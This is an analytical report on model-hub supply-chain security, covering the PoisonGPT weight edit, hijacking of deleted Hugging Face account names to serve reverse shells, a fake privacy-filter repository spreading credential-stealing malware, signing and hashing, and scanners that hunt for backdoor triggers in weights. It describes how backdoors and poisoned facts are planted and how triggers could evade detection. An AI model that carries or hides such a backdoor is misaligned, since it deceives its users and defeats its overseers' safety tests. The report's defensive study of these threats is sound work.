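An attacker can tamper with a repository's code or with the model's weights, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate threats. Malicious code is ordinary malware, which existing scanners look for. Poisoned weights are numbers that someone has changed to alter what the model writes, and they contain no program.

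### PoisonGPT: one false fact in 2023

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how their company, Mithril Security, had poisoned the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon but otherwise answered much as before. The case is now mainly of historical interest.

Mithril used ROME (rank-one model editing), which adds a small term to a weight matrix. The term has the same form as a LoRA adapter with an inner dimension of 1. ROME calculates it to change the model's answer about one subject ("first man who landed on the moon") while changing other facts as little as possible. Mithril then uploaded the model under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h".

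The original and altered models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. ToxiGen is a weak test of that conclusion, because nobody would expect changing a fact about the moon landing to affect the score. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester who doesn't know which fact has changed is unlikely to ask it.

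The deception was mild, since the page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril admitted what it had done. Mithril was also promoting a product, since the same article invited readers to join the waiting list for AICert, its provenance tool. The attack depended on people misspelling a name, and Huynh and Hardouin note that only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account.

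### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker can use a model's real name instead of a misspelled one if that name becomes available. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone else can register its name. The new owner can then recreate a model at its old address, and any program that loads the model by name will download the new owner's files.

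If the original owner deletes the account, programs that request the model get an error until somebody takes the name, so a team has a chance to notice. A takeover is harder to notice if the models were transferred first. Suppose one company buys another, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing products keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops and the products load the attacker's model without interruption.

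Unit 42 tried this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their catalogues. Google's Vertex AI still listed models as verified even though their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. Deploying the model through Vertex AI gave them access to the container that ran it, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the machine serving the model. They also found vulnerable entries in Google's Kaggle catalogue and in thousands of public code repositories, some well known.

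After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and it now blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 describes no other platform change and warns that the risk remains. Google's scan doesn't protect programs that download directly from Hugging Face. A scan for missing accounts could also overlook a name that an attacker registered before the scan ran.

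Unit 42 carried out these takeovers itself and doesn't report any by criminals. The opportunity may still be fairly common. Chen and colleagues found that parent models often disappear from Hugging Face, although a name becomes free only if the whole account is removed.

### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a model card copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The instructions differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script.

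That script, `loader.py`, first displayed fake training output. It then called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which, despite its name, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. After several more downloads, a program collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the whole machine as compromised. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change what the malware did without changing any files on Hugging Face.

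The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer doesn't give a similar breakdown for the downloads.

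The number of real victims is unknown. The 244,000 figure counts requests for files, and one person can automate thousands of those. Users also had to run the script after downloading it to be harmed, and the attack failed on Linux and macOS. The inflated count probably helped the attacker, because it put the repository where real users would see it.

HiddenLayer found a similar script in six repositories under another account, anthfu. Five had "GGUF" in their names, including supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2. They looked like the thousands of community copies that accounts such as mradermacher publish, so a developer used to downloading from strangers would have had little reason to suspect them.

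Attackers have used Hugging Face for other malware. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of malicious models, reports four newly discovered samples. Hugging Face removed one of them, which contained a reverse shell, within two days of the report.

### Pinning and file hashes

A program that requests a Hugging Face model by name normally gets the latest version. Unit 42 recommends pinning the model by setting `revision` to the identifier of one commit, a saved state of the repository. Git, which manages these repositories, calculates the identifier from the files and their history, so somebody who takes over the name can't realistically put different files under the old identifier. The product would get an error instead of the attacker's model. Setting `revision` to "main" doesn't protect against a takeover, because "main" refers to the latest version.

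Some models also need Python code from a second repository. The team has to pin that code separately, or its owner can still change it.

Pinning preserves whatever the team chose, so a team that had pinned the fake privacy filter would have received the same malicious script every time. Pinning also can't keep a model available if its owner deletes it. For important systems, Unit 42 therefore recommends scanning the model and then copying it to storage the organisation controls. It also suggests searching the organisation's code for model names, which can be hidden in default settings and examples.

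A team can use a file hash to check that the model it loads is the one it tested. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing even one weight produces a different result. If the team records the hash of the file it tested, its servers can calculate the hash again before loading the model and refuse a file that doesn't match. This catches damaged downloads and files replaced on the hub or inside the company. A hash copied from the model's page is much less useful against an impostor, who can publish the matching hash for a malicious file.

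### Formats that can't run code

The older way to save PyTorch models uses Python's pickle format, which can contain code that Python runs when it opens the file. A malicious file can therefore take over a computer as soon as someone loads it. The Safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of them. GGUF also stores data instead of code, so opening either kind of file should not run any code unless the software reading it has a bug.

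The files around the weights can still contain code. Some new model designs need their own Python files, and a setting called `trust_remote_code` lets the loading software download and run them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines this risk on model hubs. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and suspicious pickle instructions. Its integration with Microsoft's Azure also requires Safetensors and a security scan, and restricts `trust_remote_code`.

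These restrictions would block many attacks like Unit 42's, but a safe weight format wouldn't have protected someone who followed the fake privacy filter's instructions and ran `loader.py` by hand. It also wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT, whose false fact was stored in the model's weights.

### What a signature covers, and who vouches for the key

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. A signature also connects the file to a publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing software lists every file in the model package, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), with a hash for each. The publisher then signs the list with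 a private key and distributes the signature as a separate file.

The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key and recalculates the hashes to check the files. The check fails if any listed file has changed. But anyone can create a key pair, so the recipient also needs a reason to believe this key belongs to the expected publisher.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists four options for signing a model. With a bare key, the recipient needs a trustworthy way to get the public key from the publisher. A self-signed certificate adds a name to the key, but the signer chose that name. With a certificate from a certificate authority, an outside organisation vouches for the name. Sigstore lets publishers sign without managing a long-lived key. The publisher logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that connects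 the signature to that account.

To check a Sigstore signature, the recipient enters the signer's expected identity and the service that should have confirmed it. The owner of the lookalike "EleuterAI" could produce a valid signature under that name, and the check would fail only for a recipient who had entered the real group's identity.

According to OpenSSF, Google and Kaggle have tested a form of model signing in which the hub signs each model at upload and ties it to the uploader's account. This could also stop re-registration, but only if the certificate distinguished the old account from a new one with the same name.

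### How many models carry a signature?

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories (0.21%). That count is too old to describe the site today, and it covers signatures on changes to a repository, not the newer signatures on whole models. For ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public code commits. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first counts repositories and the second counts individual changes.

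Some catalogues do much better at signing. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. This fits the finding of *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) that publishers sign more when a registry requires it.

However, a signature helps only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model "remains manual". An existing add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on servers, checks models before they start, but a team has to install it and label the applications it should cover.

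### A signed parent and an unsigned copy

Many teams run a compressed copy of a model, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that proves only who published it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who tampered with a model while compressing it could sign the result just as validly.

A stronger check is to repeat the compression and compare the result with the published file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. All lacked details of how the compression software had been built, but the format has no field for these details, so their absence doesn't show that the publishers were careless.

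The missing details matter because the same software can produce different files on different computers. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. The resulting tiny difference can change the scale the software uses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored 4-bit values.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories published by bartowski. They couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files using only the information on the model cards. They reproduced seven of the eight files exactly, on a common type of processor, when they also matched the rounding behaviour and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. One setting in the compression software made the results agree across the computers they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Independent checks of compressed copies are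 therefore realistic if publishers record a little more about how they made them.

Even an exact match shows only that the copy is faithful to its source. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave normally but become harmful when someone compresses them, even if that person does so honestly. Signatures have the same limit. If Mithril had signed PoisonGPT under its own name, the signature would have correctly confirmed that the file was unchanged, and the model would still have named Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

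### Searching weights for hidden triggers

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the right question. A backdoored model is harder to catch because it misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary safety tests will miss the backdoor unless they include that trigger. Microsoft, citing experiments by Anthropic, notes that later safety training may not remove the backdoor.

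Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger in the model's own output. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then collects recurring phrases from the output and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and makes its response more predictable and very different from usual. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

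It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger. It also detected five of six that had learned to write insecure code, which is harder to detect because the output varies. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

These results may not hold against a determined attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using just two combinations of trigger and behaviour. They warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Ignoring inexact versions would make the backdoor harder for the scanner to find, because at present part of a trigger is often enough to set it off.

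*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that some backdoors leak far less than others, although the paper didn't test Microsoft's full method, which uses the conversation marker and many different settings.

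*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's weights directly with its parent's and looks for unusual patterns in the changes. The method flagged every backdoored model tested. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, apparently because they had been trained with smaller steps than the others. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. The threshold for one model family is still based on a single clean model, so the false-alarm rate there is very uncertain. The method also requires knowing the parent, so teams can't use it on many models whose parent field is empty.

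A team that can't inspect a model's weights has fewer ways to check for a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed models their own output to see whether they would produce a trigger by chance. Across six backdoored models, this found a trigger in about 2% of attempts, and for one model it never did.

Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are even harder to work out. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, could work out such triggers in simple artificial examples but not in more realistic settings.

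False alarms could be a serious problem for anyone scanning a whole hub. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks adapters for image generators, detected 96.55% of backdoored adapters but also flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If one adapter in a thousand had a backdoor, scanning a thousand would produce about 110 warnings, about 109 of them false. A team checking one download could investigate a warning, for instance by comparing the model's behaviour with its parent's. But a hub that automatically blocked every flagged adapter would mostly remove harmless ones.

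## How often adopters check: a survey and a study of public code

Two studies give the best evidence so far on how many teams use pinning, file hashes and backdoor scans. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues asked people who publish or reuse models how they check where a model came from (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Nguyen, Le and Babar examined public code that uses models a scanner had flagged as unsafe (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

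### Who answered the survey

To find people who reuse models, Ajibode and colleagues searched GitHub in February 2026. They found 169,314 applications whose code imports a Hugging Face model, and public email addresses for 20,787 of the people who had worked on them. They invited 646 people at random to take the survey, then another 1,192 who had been active in the previous six months. Of the 1,838 invited, 95 (about 5%) answered. Among people who publish models on Hugging Face, 50 of 697 (7%) answered.

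People who spend 15 to 20 minutes on a survey about documentation and lineage probably care more about them than people who ignore the invitation, so the results are more likely to overstate checking than understate it. Ajibode and colleagues worry that people who had suffered serious failures were more eager to respond, but those people would also have had more reason to start checking.

Some respondents also skipped questions. The paper gives two different figures for the share of reusers who were neutral about how easy it is to choose a model, 51.4% and 37.9%. These fit 36 people out of 70 and 36 out of 95, so apparently only about 70 reusers answered some of the main questions.

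### How far people trace a model

Only 31.4% of reusers and 27.9% of publishers said they had been able to trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The reusers' figure matches 22 people out of 70. Even if those 70 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 22% to 43%. The paper describes this group both as people who trace lineage and as people who "have been able to" trace it, so some of the 22 may have done it only once.

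Longpre and colleagues found that few downloads go to models that have a grandparent, so this low share is less alarming than it sounds. How people verify the parent matters more.

| How they verify the parent model | Publishers | Reusers |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and model cards on the hub | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic papers | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

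Another 11.6% of reusers said they did not verify lineage. These percentages seem to count people who skipped the question as using no method. If about 70 reusers answered, the share who audit a model by hand or inspect its weights rises from 15% to about 20%. Most of the others rely on what the uploader wrote, which can't reveal a parent model that the uploader left out.

Ajibode and colleagues attribute the lack of tracing to poor documentation rather than a lack of interest. The obstacles reusers reported most often were that the parent model's creators hadn't documented it (45.3%) and that the information was scattered across several sites (42.1%). About 14% had used software for tracing lineage, but they described it as unreliable.

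Other answers suggest that many reusers also have more pressing concerns. When choosing a model, 25.0% rated disclosure of the parent model as critical, compared with 48.8% of publishers. Reusers ranked it fifth of ten kinds of information, behind the model's size, documentation, licence and test results. When they chose their three main worries from a list of eleven, 42.1% picked performance that doesn't match the claims, and 6.3% picked hidden or undocumented upstream models, the lowest share for any item. The list didn't include weakened refusals or harmful responses, so the survey didn't measure how many reusers worry about them.

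### What people do when a card is incomplete

Earlier interviews hinted that uploaders leave gaps in documentation because they are short of time. This survey provides more direct evidence, with 64% of publishers saying time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully. Only 22% said they completed the documentation for more than four-fifths of their models. About 10% said they always or often left gaps because details of the parent model were proprietary.

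Reusers look for missing information by searching GitHub, reading papers, asking in forums and running their own small tests. One asks AI assistants as a last resort. Others give up on the model. "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse", one wrote.

Rejecting badly documented models is sensible, but it works only for gaps people notice, and an empty parent field is easy to miss. The tests reusers described also mostly checked whether the model works. One person, for example, measured undocumented memory use and delays, a test that doesn't cover refusals.

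The survey also asked what people do if they learn that a parent model has a bias or a security flaw. Both groups relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing which of their models descend from the flawed one. Unlike tracing, testing can show whether the flaw survived later training, but a team will run that test only if it knows that its model descends from the flawed one.

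Publishers and reusers seem to disagree about where information belongs, although part of this may be wording. For test results, 65.0% of publishers named the README file, while the most common answer among reusers, at 37.7%, was the model card, which is the same file on Hugging Face. The disagreement about training settings seems more likely to be real, because 67.5% of publishers put them in the README and 42.0% of reusers expect a separate configuration file.

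### Resistance to bills of materials

An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, could record lineage so that programs can check it. Ajibode and colleagues asked which proposals would meet resistance. Mandatory use of SPDX 3.0, a standard format for such lists, was chosen by 60% of publishers and 34.7% of reusers, while 32% of publishers and 20% of reusers chose tools that generate the lists automatically. Respondents were predicting resistance, so their answers don't show how many of them would refuse to take part.

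Publishers expected tracking to be too much work, and one compared tracking every small data source and library to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Reusers doubted the tools. One complained of "hallucinated or incomplete data", and another said the software crashes on unusual data types.

Reusers do want some of the same information in a simpler form. The changes they most wanted included a compulsory model card template and a requirement to declare parent models and training dependencies. None chose mandatory SPDX. These priorities seem reasonable, because a tool that generates a bill of materials can't list a parent model that nobody recorded.

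### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues looked at code, which avoids relying on people who may describe their own habits too favourably. They started from a public database kept by Protect AI, a security company that scans models on Hugging Face. By January 2026 the database listed 16,977 flagged models. They searched GitHub for these models' exact names. They also searched Hugging Face for the models' fine-tuned descendants and for Spaces, the site's live demos, that used them.

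| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Declared parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned descendants |
| Live demos on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 demos |

The 22.1% is the share of flagged models that appear in somebody's code. This doesn't measure how many developers ignored a warning, because the counts don't separate code written before the flag from code written after it. The study also doesn't compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones, so it can't show whether the flags discouraged use.

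A flag also doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. The most-mentioned model on the list, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny model made by Hugging Face that developers use mainly for automated software tests.

The flags mainly concern files that can run code when someone opens or uses them. The "backdoor" category covers changes to a network's structure, not learned triggers. A fine-tune wouldn't be flagged just for answering harmful requests. The study is therefore evidence about how people handle a public security warning, and only indirectly about whether they would notice a change in a model's behaviour.

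The 419 descendants need similar care. Malicious code in a weights file doesn't normally pass to a fine-tuned model, because the training software loads the numbers and writes them to a new file. But whoever did the fine-tuning may have run the code. Only 43 of the descendants were flagged, but that doesn't show that the rest are safe. The scanner hadn't checked most descendants of the flagged model that Nguyen and colleagues examined most closely.

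That model, from the account lxyuan, classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 demos. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office work, which includes the model's name in its Hugging Face plugin and distributes the plugin as a ready-to-run package. Only four of the model's 24 fine-tuned descendants use the safer Safetensors format.

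### Following a model's name through the code

Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that weren't tests to see how developers use flagged models. This left 1,156 files in 817 repositories, about one in six of the original 5,040. The other mentions are presumably in tests, lists, documentation or other programming languages, so the original count considerably overstates how many products load a flagged model.

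They replaced every flagged name in these files with the same placeholder and used an analysis program, Joern, to turn each file into a graph. Points in the graph stand for parts of the program, such as a function call or an "if" statement. Lines show which part supplies data to another and which part decides whether another runs. The researchers then removed everything not connected to the placeholder and gave equivalent parts the same label, so that programs with different variable names could still match.

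Next, they sorted the files by framework, such as PyTorch or Hugging Face's Transformers, and searched each group for the 50 most frequent patterns that included the placeholder. They found 809 patterns and kept 195 after removing those contained in larger ones. Most fell into four types. In the first three, the code passes the name directly to a loading function, stores it in a variable first, or passes it through a function the developer wrote. In the fourth, an "if" statement decides whether to download or load the model.

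None of these patterns compared a file's hash with an expected value, verified a signature or confirmed the model's identity in any other way. Their "if" statements, a natural place for such a check, dealt with practical matters, such as which model to use or whether the computer already had a copy.

This is good evidence that such checks aren't common in public Python projects, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them. The method looks for frequent patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few careful projects make. It could also miss pinning, because the researchers simplified the graphs by deleting all fixed text except the placeholder, and a commit identifier in the `revision` setting is usually fixed text. A team could also keep its checks in a deployment script or an internal store of approved files, where a search of Python code on GitHub wouldn't find them.

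Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where code loads a flagged file in a way that could trigger the problem. By their criteria, 553 lacked the relevant protection. In 272 of these, the developer had used a function that offers no such protection, which framework makers could fix for everyone. In another 261, the developer had omitted or switched off an available setting. Omitting the setting is often less serious than switching it off, because the framework then uses its default. Since version 2.6, for example, PyTorch has by default blocked arbitrary code in a weights file from running. Many of the 553 may therefore be safe with up-to-date software, even though the code itself doesn't turn on protection.

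### Surveys from inside organisations

A company may approve models in a separate step that does not appear in public code. The most detailed survey on model approval comes from JFrog (2026), which sells software for storing and screening the components that developers use. It paid a research agency to question 1,508 IT staff in eight countries in January and February 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 55% said their organisation had an automated list of approved models and versions, 41% said it had a manual list, and 3% said anyone could use any model.

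The 96% figure probably overstates how many large organisations control which models their staff use, because the only other answer to the question was "other". A separate question about developers' tools also offered "policies but unenforced" and "developers self-govern", and 18% chose one of these or said there was no management at all. Some of the 96% would probably have chosen similar answers about models if the question had offered them.

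JFrog itself points out, correctly but with a commercial reason to say so, that a list of models is only "a list of names" if nobody scans the models for malicious files. The survey also doesn't show whether anyone traced a model's parent or tested its responses before adding it to the list. Many respondents' lists may contain few third-party fine-tunes, because 43% mainly use commercial models over the internet and only 19% mainly run open-source models themselves.

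HiddenLayer (2026), which sells model scanning, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. It reports that 93% rely on open repositories and that 73% have internal conflict over who is responsible for AI security controls. The 93% doesn't necessarily contradict JFrog's 19%, since a company can use open repositories without making them its main source of models. Neither of HiddenLayer's figures measures how many companies check a model before using it.

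Survey results on AI inventories conflict, sometimes within the same survey. In the Purple Book Community's *State of AI Risk Management 2026 report* (2026), 86% of more than 650 senior security leaders said they had a complete inventory of their AI, while 59% reported AI use outside their control. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 45% must have said both. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) describes the 59% as having "confirmed or suspected" such use, so some may only have suspected it. ArmorCode, the partner in the survey, sells security software.

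The training organisation SANS got a much more negative answer from 536 practitioners. According to Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), 63% couldn't see where AI was running or what it exposed. Backslash sponsored the survey and sells tools to close that gap. The practitioners may have a more realistic view than senior leaders, but the questions also differed, so we can't tell from the two surveys how many organisations have a usable inventory.

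### Independent evidence

The best independent survey covers only one industry. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms they regulate. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, a figure also reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

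Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. They were describing their own practices to their regulators, which gave them a reason to sound careful and makes the 24% more striking. Financial firms also face stricter rules on suppliers than most companies do, so other industries may well do worse. However, the figures cover all kinds of AI from outside suppliers, not only fine-tuned models.

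Auditors can look at records instead of asking people what they do. The Australian National Audit Office found that 74% of the AI models the country's tax office was using in August 2024 had no completed data ethics assessment. The tax office built these models itself, so the finding isn't about third-party fine-tunes, but it shows how often an organisation can fail to complete its own checks, even when the staff who built a model are available to answer questions. The audit office had also looked at 56 public bodies that used AI in 2023–24 and found that only 36 had a governance policy for it and 15 had an assurance policy, according to Mallesons' *AI governance in government*.

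No independent body seems to have measured how many organisations keep an inventory of the third-party fine-tunes they use, or how many test them before approving them.

### A rough estimate

In the survey of reusers, 22 people had traced a model beyond its parent, or 31% of those who answered the question and 23% of all 95 respondents. The survey's volunteers probably check more than other developers, so the true share for public projects is more likely to be below a quarter than above a third. By the same reasoning, probably fewer than one reuser in five audits a model by hand or inspects its weights. Code that verifies a file's identity is even rarer, though the code study can't be used to calculate a percentage.

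These estimates measure the share of developers who check models. A developer who checked one model last year and adopted ten others without checking would still count, so the share of adopted models that anyone has checked could be much lower. Neither study measured how many derived models get a safety test before they go into a product, so there is no basis for even a rough estimate.

An auditor could find out how often a company checks its models by sampling them at random and asking for three records for each: the parent model, the hash of the approved file, and the results of a safety test on that file. The Australian auditors' count of missing assessments shows that this kind of check is practical.

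## Testing a model's lineage from its weights

When nobody has recorded a model's parent, testers can often identify it from the weights. In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for comparing weights. Several research groups have also published tests, including some that need only a model's responses. These tests are quite accurate on ordinary fine-tunes, but none measures whether a fine-tune is safe.

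### Why weights reveal more than a configuration file

A configuration file, like the one published with Rakuten AI 3.0, can hint at a model's lineage but can't prove it. Cisco points out that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral share the same building blocks, so the file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained new ones. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues collected 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. The models belong to six separately trained families, so 141 of the 210 possible pairs are unrelated despite sharing a design.

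Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, and different starting weights lead to different final weights, even with the same data. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models with the same design, data and method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, their tests still gave no clear sign that the two models were related. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

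Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two models' weights. Each weight in one model is multiplied by the weight in the same position in the other, and the sum of these products is divided by the product of the two lists' lengths (a list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Identical lists have a cosine of 1, and unrelated lists have a cosine near 0.

Suppose a parent has the four weights (3, −1, 2, −2) and its fine-tune has (3.1, −0.9, 2, −2.1). The products of the matching weights add up to 9.3 + 0.9 + 4 + 4.2 = 18.4. The lengths of the two weight vectors are about 4.243 and 4.339, which multiply to about 18.41, so the cosine is 18.4 / 18.41, or about 0.999. For an unrelated model with the weights (1, 3, 2, 2), the products with the parent's weights are 3, −3, 4 and −4, which add up to 0, so the cosine is 0.

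Two unrelated models could easily have a high cosine similarity by accident if only four weights were compared, but with half a million, chance typically produces a cosine of only about 0.001. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared samples of about that size from each type of layer. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine of 0.998 with its full-precision parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

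### What counts as descent

Cisco published a definition of provenance with its kit because reviewers could otherwise disagree about whether two models are related. Under this definition, two models are related only if a chain of changes to trained weights connects them. The chain can include further training, distillation, mechanical changes such as quantisation or merging, and exact copying. A shared design, tokenizer, set of training data or family name doesn't count, so Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B are unrelated. If the evidence is unclear, reviewers should treat the models as independent, because a false accusation of copying can do immediate harm.

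Distillation is hard to fit into this definition. A distilled model may contain none of the weights of the model it learned from, so comparing weights can miss the connection. Zhu and colleagues class such models as independent. Cisco counts "formal" distillation as lineage but not training on generated text alone, and this distinction is hard to apply to the small DeepSeek-R1 models. A weight test can at least identify the Qwen or Llama weights in them.

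### How the Model Provenance Kit works

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* first compares the models' configurations. According to its documentation, if their structures match closely enough, the kit returns "Confirmed Match" and bases the final score on the configurations alone. This saves time, but it conflicts with Cisco's own warning that a configuration can't show who trained the weights. Cisco reports that the kit correctly separates Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture, but a team shouldn't count on the configuration check to separate every such pair. The team should also read the weight score, labeled the identity score in the kit.

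The identity score combines five signals, three of which use embeddings or normalisation layers. An embedding is the list of numbers a model stores for a token, and a normalisation layer is a small layer that rescales the numbers passing through the network.

| Signal | What the kit measures | How it compares two models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How similar the embeddings of selected tokens are to one another | Correlation between the two patterns of similarity |
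| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of the embeddings, which partly reflect how often each token appeared in training | Cosine between the two histograms |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the normalisation layers, which change little in fine-tuning | Cosine |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Correlation between the two curves |
| Weight-value cosine | Weights in corresponding layers | Average cosine |

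Embedding anchor similarity compares the relationships between embeddings within each model. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "tax" in the parent, it probably still is after fine-tuning, even if all three embeddings have moved. Cisco's announcement describes the last signal as a direct comparison of weights, but its documentation describes it as a comparison of statistical summaries of each layer. Unrelated models could have similar summaries, so the difference matters when interpreting that signal by itself.

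The kit takes a weighted average of the five signals. If it can't calculate one, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and gives the others more weight. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses a more cautious rule. It replaces a missing signal with the average value for unrelated models, so that a lack of evidence can't make a match look stronger.

In its published test, Cisco treated a score of 0.70 or more as a match. In its documentation, Cisco now describes scores above 0.75 as "high-confidence" and those between 0.65 and 0.75 as "weak", so a model that scored just above 0.70 is worth checking further.

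Cisco also measures how similar the tokenizers are but leaves this out of the score. Models from independent developers often use the same tokenizer, as StableLM and Pythia do, and counting it would make them look related.

A team can compare two models directly or scan one model against a database of fingerprints from about 150 base models in 45 families. The kit runs on an ordinary processor, but it needs the weights, so it couldn't have helped Cursor's customers identify the parent of Composer 2. A scan can also miss a parent that isn't in the database. Cisco warns on the database's Hugging Face page that new or rare designs may not match anything and that scores are not legal proof of lineage.

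### Four errors in 111 pairs

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, including deliberately difficult ones, and it made four errors in total. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports 98.1% precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) and 94.6% recall (the share of related pairs it found).

| | Kit reported a match | Kit reported no match |
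|---|---|---|
| 55 related pairs | 52 | 3 |
| 56 unrelated pairs | 1 | 55 |

The kit found every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a much narrower one with four layers, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary. Such changes can explain the three missed relationships, but not why the kit matched two unrelated models.

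Cisco ran this test itself. It also used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to set the weight of each signal. The kit may therefore do somewhat worse on models that weren't used to design it.

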